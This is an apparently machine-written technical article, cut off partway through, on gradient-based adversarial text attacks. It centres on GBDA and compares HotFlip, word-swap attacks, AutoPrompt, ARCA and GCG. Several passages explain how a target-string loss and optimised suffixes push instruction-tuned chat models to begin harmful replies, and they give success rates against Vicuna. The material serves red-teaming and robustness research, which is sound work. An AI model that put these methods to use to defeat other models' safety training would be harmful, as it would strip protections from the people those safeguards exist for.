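# Gradient-based distributional attacks on text models (GBDA) and how well they work on large language models

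## What an adversarial text is, and why gradient descent cannot find one directly

The Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) searches for small changes in wording that cause a text model to make mistakes. It uses gradient descent to adjust a table of word probabilities for each position in the text, then draws candidate texts from the table. Its effectiveness is disputed because it works well against classifiers, which sort texts into categories, but poorly against chat models.

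Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) presented GBDA in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* as the first general-purpose gradient-based attack on transformers, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Gradient-based attacks were already routine on image models, but text models were harder to attack this way because of how a transformer takes in its input.

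### How a transformer reads text

Before a text reaches the network, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the example of a short sentence about apple pie, which is 36 units long when split into characters and 7 when split into words. Splitting into characters makes sequences very long, while splitting into words requires a huge vocabulary and leaves no way to write a word that is missing from it. Tokenizers therefore usually use common fragments such as "ing" and "pre", and keep frequent words whole. Each token has a number, its ID, and the network receives the text as a sequence of IDs.

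These IDs are only labels, so token 500 is no closer in meaning to token 501 than to token 90,000. For calculations, token $i$ becomes a one-hot vector $c_i$, with a 1 at position $i$ and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The model also has an embedding matrix $E$ with one column per token. The product $E c_i$ is column $i$, which is the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) defines the embedding layer as this product. In practice, software looks up the column instead of multiplying, with the same result. These matrices are large. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) gives about 128,000 tokens with embeddings of 8,192 numbers for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and about 262,000 tokens with embeddings of 5,376 numbers for the 27-billion-parameter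 Gemma 3.

The network's layers then process the embeddings, together with information about word order, and output a list of scores called logits. A classifier has one logit per category and outputs the category with the highest logit. A language model has one logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token by raising $e$ to the power of each one and dividing the results by their sum.

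A loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from some goal. Its gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each number that went into it changes, and one backward pass through the network computes the whole list. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and takes a small step against it. Training uses these steps to change the model's weights, whereas an attacker would like to keep the weights fixed and change the input.

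### Adversarial examples and the margin loss

Guo and colleagues start from a classifier $h$ that correctly labels an input $x$ as $y$. An adversarial example is another input $x'$ that is imperceptibly close to $x$ but for which $h(x') \neq y$. By "imperceptibly close" they mean that a typical human would not misclassify $x'$. This condition is necessary because anyone can rewrite a sports report as a business report, and a classifier that then labels it "Business" is correct.

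*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives a good example of an adversarial text. The paper's news classifier labelled a report on the centenary of the Soweto township "World" with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in the report made the classifier label it "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. No reader would mistake the story for science news because of that typo.

To search for such inputs by calculation one needs a loss that falls as the model gets closer to a mistake. Guo and colleagues use the margin loss, which earlier attacks on image models had made popular:

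$$\ell_{\text{margin}}(x, y; h) = \max\Bigl(\phi_h(x)_y - \max_{k \neq y} \phi_h(x)_k + \kappa,\; 0\Bigr)$$

Here $\phi_h(x)$ is the list of logits that the classifier produces for $x$, and $\phi_h(x)_y$ is the logit of the correct label. The inner maximum is the highest logit among the wrong labels, so the attack can succeed with any of them. The constant $\kappa > 0$ is the margin by which the attacker wants this logit to exceed that of the correct label. The outer maximum keeps the loss at zero once the margin is reached.

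Suppose, for example, that the correct label "World" has a logit of 6, the highest-scoring wrong label, "Business", has a logit of 4, and $\kappa$ is 3. The loss is 6 − 4 + 3 = 5. If an edit changes the logits to 4 for "World" and 5 for "Business", the classifier is already wrong, but the loss is still 4 − 5 + 3 = 2. The search therefore continues until "Business" leads by 3. Guo and colleagues chose $\kappa$ from 3, 5 and 10.

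Low loss alone would permit any text at all, so the problem needs a constraint:

$$\min_{x' \in \mathcal{X}} \ell(x', y; h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(x, x') \leq \varepsilon$$

The set $\mathcal{X}$ contains every possible input, $\rho$ measures how noticeable the change from $x$ to $x'$ is, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker allows. A softer version moves the constraint into the quantity to minimise:

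$$\min_{x' \in \mathcal{X}} \ell(x', y; h) + \lambda \cdot \rho(x, x')$$

The number $\lambda > 0$ sets how heavily a noticeable change is penalized. Gradient descent can handle this form as long as $\rho$ has a gradient, and GBDA uses it. However, unlike the first formulation, it doesn't rule out texts that stray too far, because a large enough fall in the loss can outweigh the penalty.

### Two obstacles in text

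In an image classifier both formulations work more or less as they stand. In text, $\mathcal{X}$ is discrete, and $\rho$ is hard to define.

The first obstacle is that text is discrete. The gradient of the loss with respect to a one-hot vector has one entry per token in the vocabulary, and each entry estimates how the loss would respond to a little more weight on that token. Suppose the entries favour "fine" over the current word "good", and the attacker moves half a step in that direction. The result is a vector with 0.5 at "good" and 0.5 at "fine", and its embedding is the midpoint between the two columns of $E$. The network can compute logits from that midpoint, but the midpoint doesn't correspond to any token. To get back to text, the attacker has to round to one word or the other, and the loss at the rounded text may be very different from the loss at the midpoint. The gradient describes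 the effect of very small changes, whereas replacing a token changes the old word's entry by −1 and the new word's by +1. The gradient is therefore a guess, though sometimes a good one, at how a real substitution would change the loss.

Trying every possible text is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 20 positions to fill, about 2.6 million texts differ from a given one in a single token, and there are about $10^{102}$ texts in all.

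Pixels are discrete too, since image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. But brightness 130 looks almost exactly like 131, and rounding shifts a pixel by half a level at most, so an attacker can treat the scale as continuous and lose very little. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists this as an advantage of image data because gradient methods apply directly.

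In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) attacked chat models through both images and text. Their optimised images made every image-reading model they tried produce toxic text, with a 100% success rate. Several of those models were built on Vicuna, an openly available chat model, but neither of the two text attacks they ran against Vicuna itself succeeded in more than 8% of cases. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discreteness, because they let the image change by any amount, and an image has far more numbers to adjust than the 30 tokens they allowed the text attacks. Still, it shows that a chat model can be easy to manipulate through images while text that would have the same effect is hard to find.

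The second obstacle is measuring closeness. Euclidean distance is a rough but usable measure of how different two pictures look. The nearest equivalent for text is the number of edits, but a single edit can reverse a sentence's meaning. Guo and colleagues give the example of inserting the word "not". Swapping one word can have the same effect. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that a classifier should change its verdict on a one-line film review when "good" becomes "bad".

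Misspellings change a text's meaning less than word replacements do. When Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to label news items, the workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on clean items and 85.71% on items with altered characters. For whole words, they had to require that the replacement have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not allow function words to be replaced. Under those rules, they found adversarial versions of only 41 film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. That classifier was small and old, and the exact figure means little now, but strict rules about meaning still leave few attacks to find, while loose ones allow texts that a human would also label differently. GBDA addresses this with two penalties, one for unnatural wording and one for changes in meaning.

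### Access, targets and measures of success

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. The text-attack literature usually uses the term more narrowly, to mean an attack with access to the model's weights and therefore its gradients, and that is the sense used here. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be a probability for each label or, less helpfully, just the label. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind, and white-box attacks as mainly useful for finding out how a system performs in the worst case. GBDA is a white-box attack because it needs gradients at every step.

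Adversarial accuracy is the usual measure of an attack on a classifier. It is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. In Guo and colleagues' white-box test of BERT, a widely used transformer, accuracy on the AG News dataset fell from 95.1% to 3.5%. They cite 10.6% for BERT-Attack, which they considered the best earlier method. Any such comparison should include the accuracy before the attack, because a model that misclassifies a tenth of clean inputs would score only 90% even if the attack had no effect.

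Adversarial accuracy also leaves out the part of the definition about human judgment. It counts every changed answer as an error, even if the edit to the text justifies the new answer. In one successful attack shown by Guo and colleagues, the classifier's task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. GBDA changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", and the classifier stopped detecting a contradiction, as a careful reader might well do too.

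For chat models the usual measure is attack success rate: the share of attempts in which the model produces the behaviour the attack aims at, so that here a higher figure means a stronger attack. The models in question are instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers have trained them further to follow requests, and often also to refuse harmful ones. Such a model has no short list of labels to flip. The attacker instead picks a target string $y_1 \dots y_m$, the words the reply should begin with, and minimises

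$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P\bigl(y_i \mid \text{prompt},\, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}\bigr)$$

which is small when the model finds each word of the target likely after the ones before it. Carlini and colleagues aim only at the opening words because they found that a reply which starts harmfully tends to go on that way.

An attack on an AG News classifier succeeds if the model picks any of the three wrong categories out of four, whereas an attack with a target string must make the model produce particular tokens from a vocabulary of many thousands. The attacker also can't control the end of the prompt, where the chat software inserts a fixed marker that shows where the model's reply begins. The task is easier in one respect, because the text doesn't have to look natural, and Carlini and colleagues did not try to keep theirs meaningful. In the chat setting, "adversarial text" therefore means any input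 chosen by search to make the model misbehave, whether or not it is close to a harmless original.

Success rates from different papers are rarely directly comparable because each paper measures success differently. Carlini and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained a chosen toxic word, which included a few replies in which Vicuna used the word and then retracted it. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, ranked attacks mainly by how low they drove the loss, then had a grading model score the harmfulness of the replies. The ranking by harmfulness agreed closely with the ranking by loss (rank correlation 0.90).

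### Two senses of "transfer"

Claims that GBDA "transfers", or fails to, can mean two quite different things.

A transfer attack optimises a text on one model and tries it on another. Guo and colleagues fitted GBDA's probability table on GPT-2, an early language model, then drew texts from the table and tried them on BERT without using BERT's gradients. They also transferred texts across datasets, for example from a classifier trained on film reviews to one trained on business reviews. When such attacks succeed, it suggests that the models share weaknesses. It also means that a white-box method has some use against a system that the attacker can only query.

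Transferring the method means running the same algorithm again on a new kind of model, using that model's own gradients. Carlini and colleagues did this with GBDA on Vicuna. Ben-Tov and Sharif did it on four recent open models, where they gave 14 search methods the same computing budget and found GBDA among the weaker methods. These experiments test whether the search still works, and they don't move any text from one model to another.

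Whether a text found on one model fools another is a separate question from whether GBDA works when run on that other model. Texts found on GPT-2 may fool BERT even if GBDA finds nothing when run on a chat model, and an algorithm that works on every model might still produce texts that each work on only one. The favourable evidence on transfer in the 2021 paper comes only from texts passed between classifiers, while the poor results on chat models come from running GBDA directly on them.

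## Search by token substitution, from word swaps to GCG

Substitution attacks only replace real tokens with other real tokens, so they need no rounding at the end. Every text along the way is one the model could receive, so the attacker can run the model on it and measure the true loss. But there are too many possible texts to test them all, because each true loss requires a pass through the network. Substitution attacks therefore differ mainly in how they choose the few swaps to try. One family queries a classifier and takes its candidate words from another source, such as a list of synonyms. The other uses the model's gradients to estimate which swaps will help. This gradient-based family includes Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard comparison for GBDA on chat models.

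### Word swaps that need only queries

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a word-swapping attack on classifiers. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) and *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) follow the same basic procedure but use BERT to suggest the replacement words. All three are black-box attacks that need the classifier's score for each label. They rank the words of the text by importance and then, starting with the top-ranked word, work through them one at a time, proposing replacements, filtering out unsuitable ones and keeping the best of the rest.

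To rank the words, TextFooler deletes each word $w_i$ in turn from the text $X$ and records how far the score $F_Y$ of the correct label $Y$ falls:

$$I_i = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

An extra term applies if deleting the word changes the label. BAE also deletes words, while BERT-Attack replaces each with a placeholder. Either way, the attack needs about 43 queries to rank the words in a news item of 43 words, the average length in AG News, before it changes any of them. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on AG News after the attack was 80.8%, compared with 12.5% when they used the ranking.

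The three attacks differ most in where the replacements come from. TextFooler takes up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings designed for finding synonyms. A word gets the same list in every sentence, so the replacement can have the wrong meaning when the word has several. In one failure, TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man who shows the ransom money.

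BAE hides the word and uses BERT to fill the gap, the task BERT was originally trained on. The replacement therefore fits the sentence but need not have a similar meaning to the original word. If "good" is hidden in "the food was good", BERT may well predict "bad". BAE can also insert a new word next to an existing one.

BERT-Attack leaves the word it is replacing visible while BERT makes its predictions. Li and colleagues give the example "I like the cat." If "cat" were hidden, "dog" would be just as fluent, but leaving it visible keeps BERT's suggestions closer to "cat". Because no word is hidden, one pass through BERT supplies candidates for the whole text. Rare words are harder to replace because BERT's tokenizer splits them into pieces, and the attack has to combine candidates for each piece. With 50 candidates per piece, a three-piece word has 125,000 combinations. Guo and colleagues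 cite this growth as one reason GBDA works directly on tokens.

The attacks then filter out candidates that would damage the text. TextFooler requires a substitute to have the same part of speech as the original word, and the new sentence to be similar enough to the old one, as measured by a separate sentence-encoding model. BAE uses the same two checks but skips the part-of-speech check for insertions. BERT-Attack relies more on BERT's suggestions and mostly excludes only function words and, for sentiment tasks, antonyms.

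If one of the remaining candidates changes the classifier's label, the attack has succeeded. TextFooler and BAE keep the successful candidate closest in meaning to the original, while BERT-Attack stops at the first one it finds. If none succeeds, all three keep the word that lowers the correct label's score the most and go on to the next position. They never return to an earlier choice, so they can miss two swaps that work only together.

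Against BERT on Yelp reviews, TextFooler cut accuracy from 95.6% to 6.6%, using an average of 743 queries per review and changing 12.8% of the words. BERT-Attack cut it to 5.1% with 273 queries and changed 4.1% of the words. On IMDB film reviews, TextFooler left BERT with 32% accuracy. BAE did worse than TextFooler when it could only replace words, leaving 46%, but better when it could either replace or insert them, leaving 22%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that BERT's suggestions have little effect on a classifier also built from BERT. But BERT-Attack also uses BERT against BERT and does better than TextFooler, so BAE's stricter filters may partly explain its weaker result with replacements only.

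These filters don't guarantee that the meaning survives. Garg and Ramakrishnan had people label the sentiment of original and attacked reviews from three datasets. The labels were correct for 90% to 96% of the originals, 79% to 83% of TextFooler's versions and 84% to 85% of BAE's replacement-only versions. So some of the edits that fooled the classifier also changed the answer for people. Jin and colleagues give an example from a task about whether one sentence follows from another. If the first sentence is about a kid in a red hat, the second no longer follows when "kid" is replaced with "girl" in it, though the swap looks harmless. The filters also weaken the attack. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews to 11.5% with its sentence-similarity check and to 6.2% without it.

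### HotFlip's estimate of a swap

An attacker with access to the model's weights can estimate the effect of every possible swap from a single gradient, instead of testing one swap per query. Ebrahimi and colleagues used this idea in HotFlip in 2017, before any of the three query-based attacks appeared.

Let $e_a$ be the embedding of the current token at some position and $e_b$ the embedding of a candidate. With the rest of the text fixed, the loss is a function $L$ of the embedding at that position. Its Taylor expansion around $e_a$ is

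$$L(e_b) = L(e_a) + (e_b - e_a)^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}(e_b - e_a)^\top H (e_b - e_a) + \dots$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $e_a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. HotFlip drops everything after the linear term. The predicted change in the loss is then

$$\Delta(a \to b) = (e_b - e_a)^\top g$$

or in words, the new embedding minus the old, multiplied by the gradient.

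Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the same score in terms of one-hot vectors. The embedding is the product of $E$ and the one-hot vector, so by the chain rule entry $b$ of the one-hot gradient is $e_b^\top g$, and entry $b$ minus entry $a$ is the score above. They wanted to raise the classifier's training loss, so they looked for the largest positive score. An attacker who wants to lower a loss, such as the margin loss, looks for the swap with the most negative score.

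Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the current token is at (1, 0), and the gradient there is (0.5, −1). The two candidate tokens are at (0, 1) and (2, 0).

- For (0, 1), the difference from the current token is (−1, 1), and the predicted change is (−1)(0.5) + (1)(−1) = −1.5.
- For (2, 0), the difference is (1, 0), and the predicted change is (1)(0.5) + (0)(−1) = +0.5.

An attacker trying to lower the loss would choose (0, 1).

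One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every position, and scoring the whole vocabulary then takes only multiplications. To make several changes, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising partly edited texts at each step. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70 symbols and a beam of 10, each step takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes. Computing the true loss for every change would take about 140,000 forward passes. HotFlip treats an insertion or a deletion as a series of swaps, because the later characters in the word shift by one place.

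The beam search made a character-level news classifier mislabel more than 90% of texts, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only errors made with at least 90% confidence. The method was also fast enough to produce adversarial texts during training, and training a classifier on them cut HotFlip's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%.

The score is still used, and not only for attacks. Some developers don't want others to train a copy of their model on its written-out reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tests HotFlip as one way to choose the token changes that would most damage the copy's learning.

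### Why the estimate can fail

The linear term describes the loss accurately only close to the current token. Suppose that in the example above the true loss at a point $(u, v)$ is $0.5u - v + 2v^2$. Its gradient at (1, 0) is (0.5, −1), as before. Moving from there towards the candidate at (0, 1) has the following effect:

| Share of the way to (0, 1) | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss |
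|---|---|---|
| One tenth | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Half | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| All | −1.50 | +0.50 |

The swap that looked best makes the loss worse by exactly as much as the other candidate does. The error comes from the term $2v^2$, which is tiny for a small step but grows with the square of the distance. There is usually no token a tenth of the way along, so the attacker can't stop there to compute a new gradient and has to make the whole jump.

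HotFlip has limited protection against errors in its gradient-based estimates. It computes a new gradient after each change, but it ranks sequences of changes by the sum of their estimated scores, so a swap with a badly wrong estimate can stay in the beam. Later methods use the estimates only to shortlist swaps, then choose from the shortlist by computing the true loss.

### Universal triggers and AutoPrompt

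HotFlip edits one text at a time. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a trigger, a short string of tokens that causes the same mistake when added to any text in a dataset. They averaged the gradient over a batch of texts, so a token scores well only if it is likely to help on average. They then took the best-scoring tokens for each position in the trigger, ran a beam search over the positions from left to right, and ranked the results by the true loss on the batch.

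Wallace and colleagues cut one classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% by putting three words in front of each review, even though they had excluded words with an obvious sentiment. On a task about the relation between two sentences, a single added word made a model label 99.43% of entailments (pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first) as contradictions. The triggers are usually nonsense, and a human reader would notice them at once. Finding them is a much less constrained problem than TextFooler's, because the added words don't have to preserve anything.

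Wallace and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent, which moves the embeddings continuously and then maps them back to real tokens. They found that choosing token swaps with the linear estimate converged faster. The comparison was small and the models are now old, but it is an early case of token substitution outperforming a continuous search.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used nearly the same search to test language models' knowledge. It looked for a few extra tokens that would lead a model such as BERT to fill in a blank correctly. Hand-written prompts are a poor test of knowledge, since a model may fail only because of unhelpful wording.

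AutoPrompt updates one position at a time. It scores every token $b$ by $e_b^\top g$, leaving out $e_a$ because it is the same for all candidates and can't affect their order. It shortlists the best $k$ tokens, with $k$ usually between 10 and 100, runs the model once with each, and keeps the one that works best. It uses one batch of examples to make the shortlist and another to test it, so a token that happens to suit the first batch is less likely to be chosen. On film reviews, Shin and colleagues raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, from 85.2% with a hand-written prompt to 91.4% with their best AutoPrompt prompt, which was gibberish.

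### ARCA's averaged gradients

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) extended the search to models that write text. Its method, ARCA, searches for a prompt and an output together, such as a harmless prompt that the model continues with something toxic. Like AutoPrompt, ARCA updates one position at a time and computes the exact score of each token on a shortlist, but it makes the shortlist differently.

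The first change matters when the search can alter the output as well as the prompt. An output token affects the objective through its own probability given the tokens before it, and through its influence on the probabilities of the tokens after it. The gradient with respect to the token's embedding captures only the influence on later tokens. The last output token has no later tokens to influence, so that part of the gradient is zero. A forward pass already gives the exact probability of every possible token at the position being changed, so ARCA uses those probabilities for the first effect and estimates only the rest.

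The second change deals with large jumps, since, as Jones and colleagues note, first-order approximations "degrade with distance". ARCA puts several random tokens in the position, computes the gradient at each and averages the results, rather than using the gradient at the current token. In the example above, the gradient is (0.5, 3) at the candidate (0, 1) and (0.5, −1) at (2, 0), so the average is (0.5, 1). This average correctly predicts a change of +0.5 for both candidates. The match is exact only because the example is so simple, but it shows how gradients at other tokens can correct a misleading one at the current token.

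Jones and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, and one of their experiments supports it. When the desired output is fixed, the exact probabilities don't affect the ranking, so any advantage ARCA has over AutoPrompt comes from the averaging. Among three-token toxic outputs that at least one tested method could get GPT-2 to produce, ARCA succeeded on 58% and AutoPrompt on 29%.

### GCG and the choice of position

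Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied the same idea to chat models. Their attack, GCG, adds a suffix to the user's request and changes the suffix's tokens to make the reply more likely to start with a chosen target string. At each step, it uses the one-hot gradient to shortlist replacement tokens for every position in the suffix. It then randomly samples swaps from all the shortlists, computes the true loss for each and makes the swap with the lowest loss.

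In the main experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens and each position had a shortlist of 256, giving 5,120 possible swaps. GCG checked 512 of them per step for 500 steps, or 256,000 in total. These checks take much more compute than the backward pass that produces the shortlists.

GCG differs only slightly from AutoPrompt, which picks one position at each step and tests swaps only there. GCG tests swaps across all positions. Zou and colleagues found that, with the same number of swaps tested per step, GCG made the chat model Vicuna produce an exact target string in 88% of cases, against 25% for AutoPrompt. They don't explain the gap in detail, but a likely reason is that at many positions the current token is already about as good as any alternative. AutoPrompt wastes a step whenever it picks such a position, while GCG needs only one good swap somewhere in the suffix.

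GCG can also search for one suffix that works on many requests, much like a universal trigger. It sums the gradients and losses over the requests, and adds a new request only after the suffix works on the earlier ones. The sums can also include several models if they share a tokenizer, because entry $b$ of each one-hot gradient then refers to the same token.

The table sets out how the five gradient-guided searches differ.

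| Method | What the tokens are optimised for | Positions open to change at each step | What decides between swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | One text | All | Estimated loss |
| Universal triggers | A batch of texts | All, from left to right | True loss of a shortlist |
| AutoPrompt | A batch of texts | One | True loss of a shortlist |
| ARCA | One prompt, with or without its output | One | True objective for a shortlist |
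| GCG | One request, or several requests and models | All | True loss of a random sample from the shortlists |

Recent work suggests that the gradient plays a modest role in GCG. *ADAPT* (2026) tested the gradient's estimates while searching for texts that strongly activate particular features inside a language model. The experiment drew swaps from a shortlist of the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients and recorded which ones lowered the loss. The successful swaps were spread almost evenly over the ranking, so a token near the top was not much more likely to help than one further down. This suggests that the order within the shortlist carries little information, which fits GCG's practice of sampling from it at random. The gradient may still be useful for choosing the shortlist, since the experiment only compared tokens already on it.

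*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) removes the backward pass from GCG. A learned predictor estimates the gradient from the model's internal activations during the forward pass, and the rest of GCG stays the same. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, because the attack still uses the true loss to choose each swap. GBDA depends far more on gradients, because it tests real tokens only at the end.

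### Gumbel sampling before GBDA

GBDA makes its search continuous with the Gumbel-softmax, a differentiable approximation to drawing one item at random according to a list of probabilities. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had already used this technique in a text attack, under the name Concrete distribution. It split the attack into two stages, first choosing which $k$ positions to change and then choosing a new word for each.

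Their Greedy Attack masks each position in turn and queries the classifier to find the $k$ most important, then queries it again with every word from a small dictionary at each of those positions. For word-level classifiers, the dictionary was the 500 most frequent words, so changing two words in a 300-word review takes about 1,300 queries.

The Gumbel Attack avoids most of these queries by training two neural networks in advance. One network gives each position a probability, and the other gives a probability to each dictionary word at each position. Gradients can't pass through an ordinary random draw of a word, so Yang and colleagues replaced the draw with a Gumbel-softmax sample, a list of weights that add up to 1. They gave the classifier the average of the word embeddings with those weights, which let its gradient reach the two networks. After training, the networks pick the most probable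 positions and words for any new text without querying the classifier.

This made the Gumbel Attack the fastest method in their tests, but not the strongest. With two words changed in each IMDB review, the classifier's accuracy fell by 75% under the Greedy Attack and by 25% under the Gumbel Attack. Human accuracy on the altered reviews fell by 10.5% and 7.5%, respectively. The result is weak evidence against Gumbel sampling itself, because the Greedy Attack runs a new search for each text, while the Gumbel Attack relies on what its networks learned from other texts.

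GBDA keeps the Gumbel-softmax sample and the weighted average of embeddings but trains no networks. Guo and colleagues fit a separate matrix of scores to each text, with a row for every position and a column for every token in the vocabulary. All positions can change at once, and replacements are no longer limited to 500 words. They also added the penalties for unnatural wording and changed meaning, whereas Yang and colleagues relied mainly on changing very few words. After fitting, GBDA draws several texts from the resulting probabilities and tests each on the model, while the Gumbel Attack takes only the top choice.

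Yang and colleagues attacked convolutional and recurrent networks, the main types of text classifier before transformers, so their work doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues' claim to the first general-purpose gradient-based attack on transformers. Because GBDA has more freedom, each attack takes more computation. For a text of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, the matrix has 1.5 million scores, and the attacker has to fit them again for every new text.

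## How GBDA works: the relaxation derived step by step

While GBDA optimizes its table of token probabilities, the model receives blends of token embeddings instead of real text. A table that scores well on these blends may therefore still produce texts that fail as attacks.

### The score matrix

Suppose the original text $x$ has $n$ tokens and the vocabulary has $V$. Guo and colleagues write $\Theta$ for the matrix of scores, in which $\Theta_{i,j}$ is the score of token $j$ at position $i$ and can be any real number. The softmax function turns each row of scores into a list of probabilities $\pi_i$:

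$$(\pi_i)_j = \frac{\exp(\Theta_{i,j})}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp(\Theta_{i,v})}$$

The attack draws a text $z$ from the table by picking a token for each position independently, according to these probabilities. The resulting distribution over whole texts, $P_\Theta$, is the adversarial distribution.

Gradient descent adjusts scores rather than probabilities because a step taken directly on the probabilities could push one below 0 or make a row add up to more than 1. Scores can take any value, since the softmax turns any row of scores into valid probabilities.

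At the start, every score is 0 except that of the original token at each position, which Guo and colleagues set to a constant $C$ of 12 or 15. Since $e^0 = 1$, each of the other $V - 1$ tokens adds 1 to the sum in the softmax, and the original token has probability

$$\frac{e^C}{e^C + V - 1}$$

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens. With $C = 12$, $e^C$ is about 162,755, so the original token's probability is 162,755 / (162,755 + 30,521) = 0.842. The other 30,521 tokens share the remaining 0.158 equally. In a 20-token text, a draw from this initial table therefore changes about 3.2 tokens on average (20 × 0.158), each to a random token from the vocabulary.

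| Starting score | Probability of the original token | Probability of each other token | Expected changes in 20 tokens | Chance of drawing the unchanged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.842 | 0.0000052 | 3.2 | 3% |
| 15 | 0.991 | 0.0000003 | 0.2 | 83% |

So with a score of 12, the search starts from slightly scrambled versions of the text, and with 15, it starts mostly from the text itself. The same score has less effect with a larger vocabulary, so with 128,000 tokens, a score of 12 would give the original token a probability of only 0.56.

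### The expected loss and what it guarantees

The attacker wants texts drawn from the table to have a low loss, so the natural goal is to minimise the average loss over draws:

$$\min_{\Theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_\Theta}\, \ell(z, y; h)$$

Here $\ell$ is the margin loss, $y$ the correct label and $h$ the classifier, as before. Written out in full, the expected loss is the sum over every possible text of its loss multiplied by its probability:

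$$L(\pi) = \sum_{z} \ell(z, y; h) \prod_{i=1}^{n} (\pi_i)_{z_i}$$

A small example shows the shape of this function. Suppose a text has two positions, and each can either keep its token or take one particular replacement. The original text has a loss of 2. Replacing only the first token raises the loss to 5 and replacing only the second raises it to 4, but replacing both lowers it to 0. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the first and second replacements, the expected loss is

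$$2(1-p)(1-q) + 5p(1-q) + 4(1-p)q + 0 \cdot pq = 2 + 3p + 2q - 7pq$$

This is a straight line in $p$ for any fixed $q$, and in $q$ for any fixed $p$. Such a function is called multilinear. The survey *Submodular Functions* (2009) shows that the average of any function on sets under independent yes-or-no draws is multilinear. With many options per position, as in GBDA, the average is linear in each row of probabilities, up to a constant. *An Analytic 0.48-Approximation for Non-Monotone k-Submodular Maximization under a Matroid Constraint* (2026) uses this version of the result.

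A straight line is lowest at one of its ends, so an attacker could round the probabilities to 0 or 1 one at a time without raising the expected loss. In the example, the expected loss at $p = q = 0.5$ is 2.75. Setting $p$ to 1 lowers it to 2.5, and then setting $q$ to 1 lowers it to 0. *On Symmetric Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (2022) reviews the general theorem that, for yes-or-no choices, no fractional point can do better than the best whole-number point.

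It follows that no table has a lower expected loss than the best single text. A simpler reason is that an average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, which *Variational Optimization* (2012) uses as the basis of a general method for discrete problems. But a table can come as close as one likes to the best text's loss by putting nearly all the probability on that text, as *Bayesian Variational Optimization for Combinatorial Spaces* (2020) also notes for distributions that are flexible enough. The probabilities never reach exactly 1, because the scores are finite. The best discrete loss is therefore the infimum of the expected loss, meaning the greatest value that the expected loss never goes below.

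This shows where the best solution lies, but gradient descent may not find it. In the example, the slope in $p$ is $3 - 7q$, so descent increases $p$ only if $q$ is above 3/7. Similarly, it increases $q$ only if $p$ is above 2/7. If both start at 0.158, descent reduces both and ends at the original text with a loss of 2, although a text with a loss of 0 exists. Greedy word-swap attacks have the same weakness.

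### Mixed embeddings

Computing the expected loss exactly is impossible in practice, because it requires the loss of every possible version of the text, and a 20-token text with BERT's vocabulary has about $5 \times 10^{89}$ versions. The attacker can estimate the average from a few draws, but can't get a gradient by differentiating through a draw. A small change in a score usually leaves the drawn token the same, which makes the gradient zero, and occasionally switches it abruptly to a different token.

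One way around this is the score-function estimator, which runs the model on real draws and raises the probability of the tokens in the draws with low loss. It needs only the loss of each draw, and its estimates are correct on average. But *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) points out that the estimates vary widely between samples, and that this variation grows with the number of dimensions. That number is large in GBDA, whose matrix has hundreds of thousands of entries even for a short text.

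Guo and colleagues instead let the model accept probabilities as input. If $e(j)$ is the embedding of token $j$, they define the embedding of a whole row of probabilities as the weighted average

$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} (\pi_i)_j \, e(j)$$

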